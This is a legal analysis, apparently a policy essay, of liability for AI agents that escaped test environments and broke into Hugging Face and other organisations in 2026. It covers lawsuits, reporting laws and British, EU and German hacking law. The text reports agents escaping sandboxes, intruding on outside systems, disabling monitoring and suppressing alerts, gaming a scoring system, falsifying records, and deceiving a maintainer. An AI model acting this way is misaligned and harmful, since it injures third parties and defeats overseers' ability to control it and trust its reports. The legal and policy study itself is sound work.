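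Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that advanced AI belongs in this category, alongside blasting and nuclear waste. A hacking test with the safeguards off is one of the better candidates because few organizations run such tests, the agent is trying to break into something, and strangers gain no immediate benefit from the risk.

A lab has two good answers. First, the test requires a risk of physical harm, and the harm so far has been mostly to data. Second, reasonable care could have prevented at least some of the intrusions, since an agent on a network with no outside connection cannot attack a company over the internet. The second answer becomes weaker if agents keep escaping from well-designed networks through previously unknown flaws.

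Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability partly because it would apply too broadly, making a developer pay, for example, when someone learns to code from its model and later uses the skill to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. This objection is weaker against a rule limited to hacking tests, where the developer's own agent does the damage.

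Ramakrishnan also objects that liability of any kind discourages companies from investigating and disclosing dangers, and that strict liability may make this worse because any link a company finds between its model and an injury could require it to pay. This objection applies directly to evaluations. Anthropic's search of its old runs alerted organizations that might otherwise never have learned who had entered their systems. A lab that had to pay for every intrusion, however careful it had been, would have more reason not to search its old transcripts.

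### Product liability for a model nobody bought

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, sometimes without proof of negligence. The injured person does not have to be the buyer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed bystanders injured by a defective car to sue its maker.

A court would first have to treat an AI model as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida did so for a chatbot. A Lawfare commentary argues that the traditional distinction between tangible products and services fits AI badly and that courts should adopt a better one.

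The main obstacle to a product liability claim over an evaluation is that product liability, unlike ordinary negligence, applies only to products that a company sells or otherwise distributes. OpenAI never distributed its internal research model. It did offer GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own test. Ramakrishnan concludes that product liability does not cover internal use, and that giving a model to a trusted tester is not a commercial distribution either. A product liability claim over Anthropic's tests with Irregular would probably fail because Irregular was such a tester.

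A claimant could more easily describe Artifactory as a product, because JFrog supplies it to customers. But product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss, so Hugging Face would still need to show damage to property.

### Weak passwords and the victim's share of fault

The lab can also argue that the affected organization contributed to its own loss. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Claude models entered the three organizations' systems through weaknesses that included poor passwords and services that required no login. The Modal customer's application also required no login.

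California reduces damages by the claimant's share of fault, under *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975). If a company suffers a compensable loss of $500,000 and the jury finds it 20% responsible, it recovers $400,000. Most other states use a similar rule but deny recovery if the claimant's share reaches half or, in some states, exceeds half. A few deny recovery if the claimant was at fault at all. AB 316 expressly lets defendants present evidence of others' fault.

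A weak password does not authorize anyone to enter, so it affects the amount of damages but does not excuse the intrusion. The claimant could also argue that an evaluator who builds a tool to find weak passwords should expect outsiders to have them. Still, a jury could reasonably hold a company responsible for protecting customer data with a password that any criminal might have guessed.

The argument is weaker against Hugging Face. Agents found its users' credentials in a public dataset, so the users who exposed them may deserve some of the blame. Hugging Face faced hundreds of agents using previously unknown flaws, and it detected the intrusion itself. Courts are generally much less willing to reduce damages for a victim's carelessness when the wrong was intentional, so the argument matters mainly in negligence cases.

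### Why the victims have not sued

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked OpenAI for the complete record of what the agents had done, so that researchers could study it, and for $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defenses. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on July 27 that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. The $100 million was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses, so it is of little use in predicting what a court might award.

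On July 31, CNN asked Delangue whether he would take legal action if OpenAI refused. "We don't want to," he answered (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He said Hugging Face, "a tiny startup with like 200 people", lacked the legal resources and the will to go to court. He said AI needed more collaboration and described his talks with OpenAI as "good conversations". But he called the attack a crime and wanted the law to hold companies accountable for such mistakes. In August he still had no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune.

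These reasons make sense given the law. Hugging Face would have to fund a long case against a much richer company that is also its customer, and a court might decide that most of Hugging Face's costs were purely financial. The organizations in Anthropic's incidents have not explained themselves publicly. A lawsuit could reveal their names and weak security, and might recover only a modest sum.

The affected organizations still have time to sue, and the CFAA's two-year limit would give Hugging Face until July 2028. Evidence from government cases may make a private claim cheaper to bring. An insurer that pays for a victim's response can also usually take over the victim's claim against whoever caused the loss, even if the victim would prefer to stay on good terms with the lab.

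Most private lawsuits against OpenAI have concerned matters other than unauthorized access by AI agents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five new private complaints in one week of October, including a proposed class action over the collection of children's data. Nonprofits have brought the known private suits over unauthorized access by agents. In late September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

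In November, four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They are asking for court orders to change the companies' conduct, so even if they win everything, the suit would not pay for any affected organization's losses.

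## State investigations and lawsuits against OpenAI, August to December 2026

State attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf even when the victims of an intrusion don't want to. They can also use laws against misleading business practices and public nuisances, which don't require proof that anyone meant to break into a computer. California brought both kinds of claim against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after several public bodies pressed the company for information about the Hugging Face intrusion.

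### Demands for information

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. An investigative subpoena compels a company to hand over records before the state has decided whether the company broke the law. Senator Josh Hawley led a Senate inquiry, which could gather evidence for new legislation but could not impose liability.

By the end of September, 15 state attorneys general had jointly demanded answers from OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition saw the incident as a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly. The Pennsylvania statement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but most of the agents were running on an unreleased one. Consumer protection cases usually start from a product a company sold to the public or a public statement it made, so a state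 that sues over an unreleased model has to rely on the company's statements or on the danger to outsiders.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT in June. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including two for negligence, two for product liability and one for public nuisance. On September 28, Florida's attorney general requested a temporary injunction in that case against developing models without independent oversight. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix noted. Those suits are about harm to ChatGPT's users, not hacking.

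### The LASST lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a private New York nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion on September 29, suing OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting.

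LASST accuses OpenAI of violating § 502, California's hacking statute. But § 502 lets only the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue, and LASST owned none of the computers that the agents entered. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The "unlawful" part lets a plaintiff treat a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition, which lawyers call "borrowing" that law.

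A plaintiff who bases a claim on a violation of another law must still prove that law's elements, and § 502 requires knowledge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST also alleges OpenAI knew its agents were out of control.

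The escapes that OpenAI's staff noticed in May support part of this allegation, but nothing public shows that anyone at OpenAI knew of the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening. LASST would have to persuade the court that a company knowingly causes a break-in if it keeps running agents that it knows can escape. The group also quotes agents that called their own conduct "out of scope and unethical", but these quotes help its case only if a court attributes an agent's reasoning to the company.

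LASST also cites AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from using their AI's autonomy as a defense. The law does not establish the missing knowledge. Its wording is also a problem for LASST because it covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents harmed Hugging Face. LASST's own injury is the staff time it spent responding.

That injury also determines whether LASST can sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the UCL has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. LASST says that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to explaining the incident to regulators, civil society and the public, and that it gave three briefings.

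The main precedent helps LASST. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' group spent 200 to 250 staff hours responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The California Supreme Court held that diverted staff time can count as lost money or property if the organization was responding to a threat to its existing mission and the work was not done for the lawsuit. Dozens of hours should be enough, since the loss can be small. OpenAI's better argument is that a group of lawyers concerned with AI safety would have given such briefings anyway, or gave them to prepare its case. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view of similar injuries in 2024, but its decision concerned federal courts and does not bind California's.

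LASST seeks an injunction rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, including through its agents. Judges are often reluctant to issue an order that merely tells a defendant to obey the law. The word "knowingly" also weakens the proposed order, because it would not have prohibited the agents' entry into Hugging Face in July if OpenAI did not know they would do it. An order requiring OpenAI to check that its test network is isolated and to monitor its agents would address the problem more directly.

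An OpenAI spokesperson called the intrusion serious but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

### What California alleges

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. Less than seven weeks later, he sued the same two OpenAI entities in the same court. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the BBC described the case as apparently the first a US state had brought over the incident.

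The California Attorney General argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The difference would be crucial in a hacking prosecution, because only ignoring a sign suggests knowledge. The state's wording lets it pursue its claims without yet choosing between the two.

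Bonta also says that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, the company said it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes (sealed research environments) strong enough to prevent escapes. The state contrasts those assurances with the July attack and OpenAI's alleged failure to follow its own policies.

The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, the figure in the complaint that attracted the most attention. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. "Loss of control" is a broader category than "break-in", so the figure does not mean that agents hacked 80 outside organizations. Still, that many incidents would make it harder for OpenAI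 to present the July incident as a surprise.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents that the state describes. Agents allegedly targeted RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, the Wikimedia Foundation, and a German website called DseWiki. They also took data from Australian government websites. In one case they gained administrator control inside OpenAI and reached the system where the company keeps its passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations about intrusions by its agents, and the state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

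Bonta made these allegations "on information and belief", a standard phrase meaning that the state believes them but has not yet proved them. OpenAI has acknowledged the intrusion and the earlier escapes, but the claims that its public statements were misleading and those about its internal policies and culture remain allegations.

The complaint invokes the UCL and the Civil Code section on abating public nuisances. It brings no separate claim under § 502, although the intrusion is central to the case. This omission does not mean the state has concluded that OpenAI complied with § 502, because the attorney general did not own the affected computers and so could not bring the statute's civil claim, as Hugging Face could. He could have filed criminal charges, but would have had to prove knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt. The state could still borrow § 502 through the UCL, as LASST did, but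 it would face the same problem of proving knowledge.

| Claim | What California would have to prove | Mental state |
|---|---|---|
| UCL, fraudulent practice | OpenAI made statements that were likely to deceive the public | None |
| UCL, unfair practice | The way OpenAI ran its tests did more harm than good, or conflicted with a policy found in existing law | None |
| UCL, unlawful practice | The way OpenAI ran its tests violated another law | Whatever the other law requires |
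| Public nuisance | OpenAI created or helped create a condition that substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right of the public and affects a considerable number of people | Probably knowledge of the danger, but no intent to cause harm |

### The claim that OpenAI misled the public

The deception claim is probably the strongest of these. California courts ask whether a statement was likely to mislead members of the public. Unlike a private plaintiff, the attorney general does not have to find a customer who relied on the statement or lost money. He also does not have to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false.

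He needs specific statements, though. A promise to take safety seriously is probably too vague to deceive anyone, while a claim that OpenAI runs dangerous tests in a sealed environment under constant monitoring can be true or false. The dates of the statements also matter, because a description of the test environment that was accurate in April could have become misleading by June if OpenAI kept repeating it after agents had reached the internet.

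OpenAI might argue that its safety publications are scientific or political speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a similar UCL case go ahead over Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The court treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was describing its own business to potential customers. An OpenAI web page about its testing fits that description well, more so than a technical paper written for other researchers.

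The "unfair" claim is less predictable because California's appeals courts disagree about which test applies in consumer cases. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. Under that test, OpenAI could argue that society benefits when a lab learns what its models can do before release. The state could accept this but argue that an isolated, monitored test would have produced much the same knowledge at less risk to outsiders. Other courts require a link to a policy in existing law. The state could cite § 502, which shows that the legislature wanted to protect computers from unauthorized access.

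### Whether an attack on a few companies injures the public

Governments have long used public nuisance claims against polluted water and obstructed roads. California's definition of a nuisance dates from 1872 and covers things that injure health, offend the senses or obstruct the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time.

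Taken alone, the Hugging Face intrusion fits this definition poorly. The agents took over servers, which arguably obstructed the use of property, but they mostly copied data. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, among other data. The harm fell on Hugging Face and a handful of account holders, so it was a private wrong despite the wide publicity.

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, whether harm is a public nuisance depends less on the number of victims than on whether they lost something that belongs to the public. For example, if a factory pollutes a stream and a hundred landowners downstream can no longer use the water on their land, that alone does not make the pollution a public nuisance, but it becomes one if it closes a public beach or kills fish that everyone is entitled to catch.

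This makes some of the later incidents more useful to California than the Hugging Face attack. Programmers everywhere download code from RubyGems, and anyone can read Wikimedia's sites, so disrupting either is more like closing a public beach. California would still have to show substantial interference, and an agent that probes a public website without affecting its users has caused little.

The state's other theory is that the danger itself is the nuisance. Bonta argues that governments, businesses and ordinary internet users should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The Restatement supports the general idea, since its examples of public nuisances include storing explosives in the middle of a city and keeping a vicious dog. Both can be nuisances before anyone is hurt. Bot Mutiny reports that Bonta said at a press conference that AI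 agents could hack into the power grid, but the known incidents involved nothing on that scale.

OpenAI can argue that fear of future harm is not enough to support a nuisance claim. In *Koll-Irvine v. County of Orange* (1994), a California appeals court rejected a private nuisance claim by property owners who feared that fuel tanks at a nearby airport might explode. The attorney general has more freedom than private owners because he represents everyone exposed to the danger, and he can point to actual escapes. He would still need evidence that the danger continues. OpenAI says it has since built more isolated test environments, tightened internet access and added monitoring. If those changes work, there may be little danger left to abate.

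The state replies in the later parts of the complaint. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in internal use had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Bonta also cites the company's later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These are better evidence of a continuing danger than the July attack, because they concern the precautions that OpenAI now relies on.

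California's courts have been more willing than most to extend public nuisance to new problems. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint inside private homes because they had promoted it for that use while knowing it was dangerous. The court rejected the argument that harm inside separate homes could not violate a public right. The Oklahoma Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2021. It threw out an opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and warned against turning public nuisance into a remedy for every social problem.

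*ConAgra* also probably requires California to prove that OpenAI knew its tests endangered outsiders, though the state does not have to prove that anyone intended an intrusion. The escapes in May and June are good evidence that OpenAI knew. The nuisance claim looks weak if it rests on the Hugging Face attack alone, but it becomes plausible if the state can prove a continuing series of escapes that reached many organizations and services the public uses.

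### The remedies

California is asking for court orders to stop the alleged violations and abate the nuisance. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the UCL. Private plaintiffs cannot collect these penalties. A judge would decide the case without a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020) that defendants have no right to a jury in UCL cases of this kind.

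The penalty depends mainly on how the judge counts violations. If the judge counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If the judge instead counted each person who received a misleading statement, one million recipients would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant. The second approach has some precedent. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

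The profits are harder to identify. OpenAI did not sell the internal research model or earn anything directly from the test. California could try to claim revenue from other products by arguing that customers paid for them because they believed the company's safety assurances, but it would need evidence of that.

The court orders may matter more than the money. A judge could require verified isolation, live monitoring and outside inspection, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed. Such orders would regulate security evaluations more closely than any existing American statute does, though the judge has to rely largely on evidence from the two sides.

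### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognizing when agents depart from instructions.

The complaint about unequal treatment has some basis. Four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed their own UCL case against five AI companies, with LASST's Whitmer among their lawyers. They cite a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police and a Claude model's bypassing of a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. If California's only concern had been unauthorized actions by AI agents, it could have sued Anthropic as well.

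However, a company usually cannot defeat a civil enforcement case by showing that the state has not sued its competitors. California can also point to differences between OpenAI and those competitors. It accuses OpenAI of continuing after specific warnings, and its deception claim depends on OpenAI's own public statements. If every major lab had recognized the problem, OpenAI would also find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

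The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI responded to the investigation. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Pusateri says the company has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. A judge can settle this by comparing what the state requested with what it received.

No motion or ruling in California's case had become public by early December. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after being served to respond, so the first dispute over whether the claims are legally sufficient was still to come.

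### Why no law clearly required a report

OpenAI voluntarily announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that these laws arguably did not cover the intrusion. They wrote the analysis for the Institute for Law & AI in July, before OpenAI published its technical report.

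The three laws define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 mentions cyberattacks that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only as one possible cause of a catastrophe on that scale. The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

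The remaining category does not require injury or damage, but a model's behavior has to meet three conditions:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.
- The incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the first condition was uncertain, because the agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task. The evidence for it grew stronger in August, when METR and Redwood reported the agents' attempts to fool the scoring system and signs of falsified records. The second condition was arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not deception. The third was the hardest to meet, because the harm was limited and any connection to mass injury was remote. OpenAI could reasonably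 have decided it had nothing to report.

The agents that disabled OpenAI's monitoring in the fall seem closer to this category, because they interfered with the developer's controls during ordinary internal work. OpenAI could still dispute whether their actions involved deception or catastrophic risk.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but the developer must first decide whether the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena object to requiring proof that a model was deceptive or that the danger had increased before anyone has to file a report, because regulators often need the report to find that out. Even a mandatory report could contain little more than the date and a summary.

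Ordinary data-breach laws generally require the organization that holds personal data to notify the people affected. When an AI agent enters a company's systems without authorization, that duty falls on the company, which may not have noticed the intrusion, rather than on the lab whose logs contain the evidence.

Arnold and Llerena propose a lower reporting threshold. Developers would report loss of control and theft of a model even if nobody was hurt, and other events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures. The rules would cover unreleased models, since labs often test those with the fewest safeguards. Regulators could revise the categories and demand details such as how the agents escaped, whether there had been earlier warnings and how quickly the lab told the victims.

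They also want to limit the burden of reporting. A developer could file a short notice while it was still dealing with an incident and a full report later, and could report less urgent events periodically. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets, but agencies could share reports with the federal government, allied countries and companies exposed to the same software flaw. The law would set minimum standards for risk assessments so that a company could not escape its duties by looking less carefully.

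A rule like this would probably have required OpenAI to report the escapes in May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face, if its staff had recognized them as a loss of control. It would have done less in Anthropic's case, because the company did not know about its first intrusion for about three months. To catch incidents like that, a law would also have to require labs to review their evaluation logs. Lawmakers would need to decide whether claimants may use the reports as evidence against the labs in court.

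## The law in Britain, the European Union and Australia, since August 2026

Labs and evaluators may also have to answer to courts and regulators outside the United States. A British government body, AISI, ran one of the tests that went wrong in July 2026, and a month earlier an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal. Foreign hacking laws resemble the CFAA because the United States, Britain, Australia and most EU countries have joined the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime. The laws differ most in how they treat companies.

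### What the Budapest Convention requires

Under Article 2, each country must make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and "without right". A country may narrow the offense, for example to people who get past a security measure. It may also punish careless access, but the main hacking offenses in Britain, Germany and Australia do not cover it.

Article 6 requires countries to punish people who make or supply a tool, including software, that is designed mainly for hacking, if they intend someone to commit a crime with it. Article 6(2) excludes tools made for other purposes, such as "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". A lab that gives its evaluation partner a model without filters can rely on this exclusion, but only for supplying the model. Article 2 has no matching exception for access, so the test does not excuse an agent's entry into a stranger's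 server.

Article 12 makes a company liable when someone in a leading position commits the crime for the company's benefit. It also makes the company liable when poor supervision by such a person makes it possible for someone lower down to do so. For example, if a salesman hacks a rival to win a contract, and his director never checked how he got his information, the company can be liable even though the director knew nothing about the hacking.

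The supervision rule covers only crimes by a "natural person" acting under the company's authority. If an AI agent hacks a system during an evaluation and no human meant it to hack anyone, nobody has committed a crime that a director failed to prevent. Countries can write a broader rule, and the penalty may be criminal, civil or administrative.

### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990, two years after Britain's highest court held that two men who had broken into an online service run by British Telecom had not committed forgery. Section 1 applies to anyone who causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data. The access must be unauthorized, and the person must know that it is. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

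The British offense covers more conduct than the CFAA's basic offense, because the intruder doesn't have to obtain information or even get in. The conduct requirement is also easy to apply to AI agents, since an engineer who starts a run has plainly caused a computer to do something. But the required mental state is at least as demanding. The British act states that the defendant must know the access is unauthorized, while the CFAA requires intentional access, and courts have had to work out how much the defendant must know about the missing permission.

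Section 3 covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer or its data, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. Doing an act includes causing it to be done, so a defendant cannot avoid liability by arguing that software carried it out. Since 2015, section 3ZA has covered unauthorized acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, an economy or national security. The maximum sentence is usually 14 years, but it rises to life in the most serious cases. For both offences, the person must know that the act is unauthorized, but recklessness about the impairment or damage is enough.

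An engineer who sends an agent into a hospital's server without permission, knowing it might crash the server, could therefore be guilty under section 3. If he believes the agent can reach only practice machines, he is not guilty under either section, even if he is reckless about the network. The same limit applies to the CFAA's offense of recklessly causing damage.

Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 creates a separate offense that covers some reckless copying. It applies to people who "knowingly or recklessly" obtain personal data without the consent of the organization responsible for it, and the only penalty is a fine. If a British evaluator's agent had taken rows of customer data, as happened in one of Anthropic's incidents, a prosecutor could have charged this offense without proving that anyone intended the access. The prosecutor would still have had to prove that someone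 was aware the agent might take such data.

### Who knew what at AISI

AISI's staff intended the agents to attack a practice network and use the internet to download tools, and they had the right to permit both. Nothing suggests that anyone there wanted the agents to deceive a software maintainer, so a section 1 prosecution would fail for lack of intent. Prosecutions under sections 3 and 3ZA would fail for lack of knowledge, at least until the alert on the morning of July 28. It would be hard to argue that staff let the attack continue after that, because they ended every run within an hour and, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, later cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

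AISI's own account is more useful to someone alleging carelessness. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) quotes AISI's admission that its design choices and configurations "enabled the behaviour" to some degree. AISI also said that the agents acted to "an extent and severity we did not anticipate", which leaves open whether it expected something milder. If it did expect that and went ahead without watching the runs live, a court could well find that it took too little care.

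Some of the agents' conduct might not be computer misuse. Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project, so submitting malicious code under a false name looks more like deception than unauthorized access. Sending files to real people is closer to the offense, because a person who ran one would have unknowingly let its code act on their computer.

Prosecuting the institute itself would be harder still. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and so belongs to the Crown, the legal name for the British state. Courts presume that a statute does not bind the Crown unless Parliament has said so or clearly implied it. The UK Supreme Court applied that presumption in *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017) and held that the ban on smoking in public places did not bind state prisons. The Computer Misuse Act has no clause applying it to the Crown. Individual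 officials don't share this protection. Section 10 of the Act preserves the powers that other laws give police and others to search computers, but running a research test gives nobody such a power.

Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people can sue the government for its employees' civil wrongs, much as they could sue a private employer. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), the Supreme Court allowed a claim by a 76-year-old woman whom officers had knocked over while arresting a suspected drug dealer. The court held that public bodies owe the ordinary duty not to injure people through their own careless acts. The ruling would help anyone who sued because AISI's agents had damaged their computer.

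The maintainer who spent hours dealing with a fake contributor has a weaker claim. The Computer Misuse Act gives victims no right to sue, and English negligence law restricts claims for purely financial loss as much as California's does. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered for the metal ruined in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but got nothing for the melts it could not start while the power was off.

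A private evaluation partner would lack the Crown's protection, but prosecutors would still need to show that someone senior enough to represent the company had a guilty mind. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the court held that a supermarket manager was not senior enough. A 2023 act lets courts attribute any senior manager's guilt to the company, but only for listed economic crimes, which do not include computer misuse. The government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed extending that rule to all crimes. Even the wider rule would rarely make a company liable if only its test engineer knew of the unauthorized access.

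### A defense for researchers and an offense of reckless release

British law has no general defense for good-faith security testing. On New Year's Eve 2004, Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated £30 through a website raising money for tsunami victims, then feared the site was fraudulent and ran a simple check on it. In October 2005 a court convicted him under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and fined him £400, although the judge regretted having to do so. His motive made no difference because he knew the site's owner had not given him permission.

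The CyberUp Campaign, a group drawn mainly from the security industry, has pressed for a statutory defense since 2020. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told a conference that the government was considering one for researchers who find and report flaws, if they meet certain safeguards. The defense is still a proposal.

The defense would help researchers like Cuthbert but do much less for an evaluator whose agent strayed. Only someone who has otherwise committed the offense needs a defense, and an evaluator who lacked the required intent or knowledge has not. An evaluator who saw the agent enter a real company's systems and let it continue would have trouble showing that he was looking for that company's flaws in order to report them.

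In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya considered reform in the opposite direction. It pointed out that section 1 does not seem to fit an intrusion nobody intended, and asked whether, and when, it should be a crime to "negligently or recklessly release" a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. The firm described this as a potential gap in the law but did not argue that Parliament should fill it.

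A recklessness offense seems reasonable if it applies to people who start an agent knowing that its containment is doubtful. A negligence offense is harder to justify, since it could criminalize an engineer for misreading a network diagram. Britain already prosecutes employers under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 if they expose the public to physical danger without doing what is reasonably practicable to prevent it. Parliament could borrow that test, but it would have to define "release", since AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, while Anthropic believed its agents had none.

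### The EU directive and German law

EU countries write their own criminal law, but Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems sets minimum rules. Article 3 requires them to punish intentional access without right when it is gained by infringing a security measure, "at least for cases which are not minor". If an agent accesses a database left open without a password, that might therefore not be an offense in a country that adopted only this minimum. It is uncertain whether the same access would violate the CFAA.

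The directive's preamble excludes criminal liability where a person acts without criminal intent. It gives two examples: someone who does not know that access was unauthorized, and someone whom a company has assigned to test its own security. The first example describes an evaluator who believed the network was closed. The second covers the planned attack on the practice machine, because its owner has agreed to it.

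Article 10 repeats the treaty's two routes to corporate liability almost word for word. The supervision route refers to a crime by "a person under its authority", without the word "natural", so a prosecutor might argue that an AI agent counts as one. However, lawmakers in 2013 are unlikely to have meant to include software.

Under section 202a of Germany's Criminal Code, for example, anyone who gains unauthorized access to specially protected data by overcoming the protection faces up to three years in prison. Like most German crimes, the offense requires intent, not just negligence. German courts find intent even if the defendant only recognized the result as a real possibility and accepted it for the sake of something else he wanted. A defendant who seriously trusted that the result would not occur was only negligent.

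In Germany, accepting a risk can count as intent even in a murder case. In 2016 two men raced through the center of Berlin at around 160 km/h, ran red lights and killed another driver. Neither wanted to kill anyone, but in 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a murder conviction against the one whose car had struck the victim, because he had accepted the deadly risk in order to win.

An evaluator could want a test score much as the driver wanted to win. If a German company had run AISI's test and admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access, a prosecutor would ask which risk its staff had in mind. They could have the necessary intent if they thought that the agents might well break into someone's computer and decided that the results were worth it. If they expected stray downloads and trusted that nothing worse would happen, they were only careless. Under the CFAA,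 even the first state of mind would probably count only as recklessness, so Germany's main hacking offense comes closest, of the laws compared here, to covering a reckless test.

German courts cannot convict companies of crimes, but authorities can fine them up to €10 million for a crime by a manager, or more if needed to take away the profit. A manager who negligently fails to supervise the business can also trigger a fine if proper supervision would have prevented an employee's offense or made it much harder. As under the treaty, someone must have committed that offense. Germany also has no statutory defense for researchers. A 2024 draft from the Justice Ministry would have protected people who enter a system to find a flaw and report it, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it.

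### A model still under test

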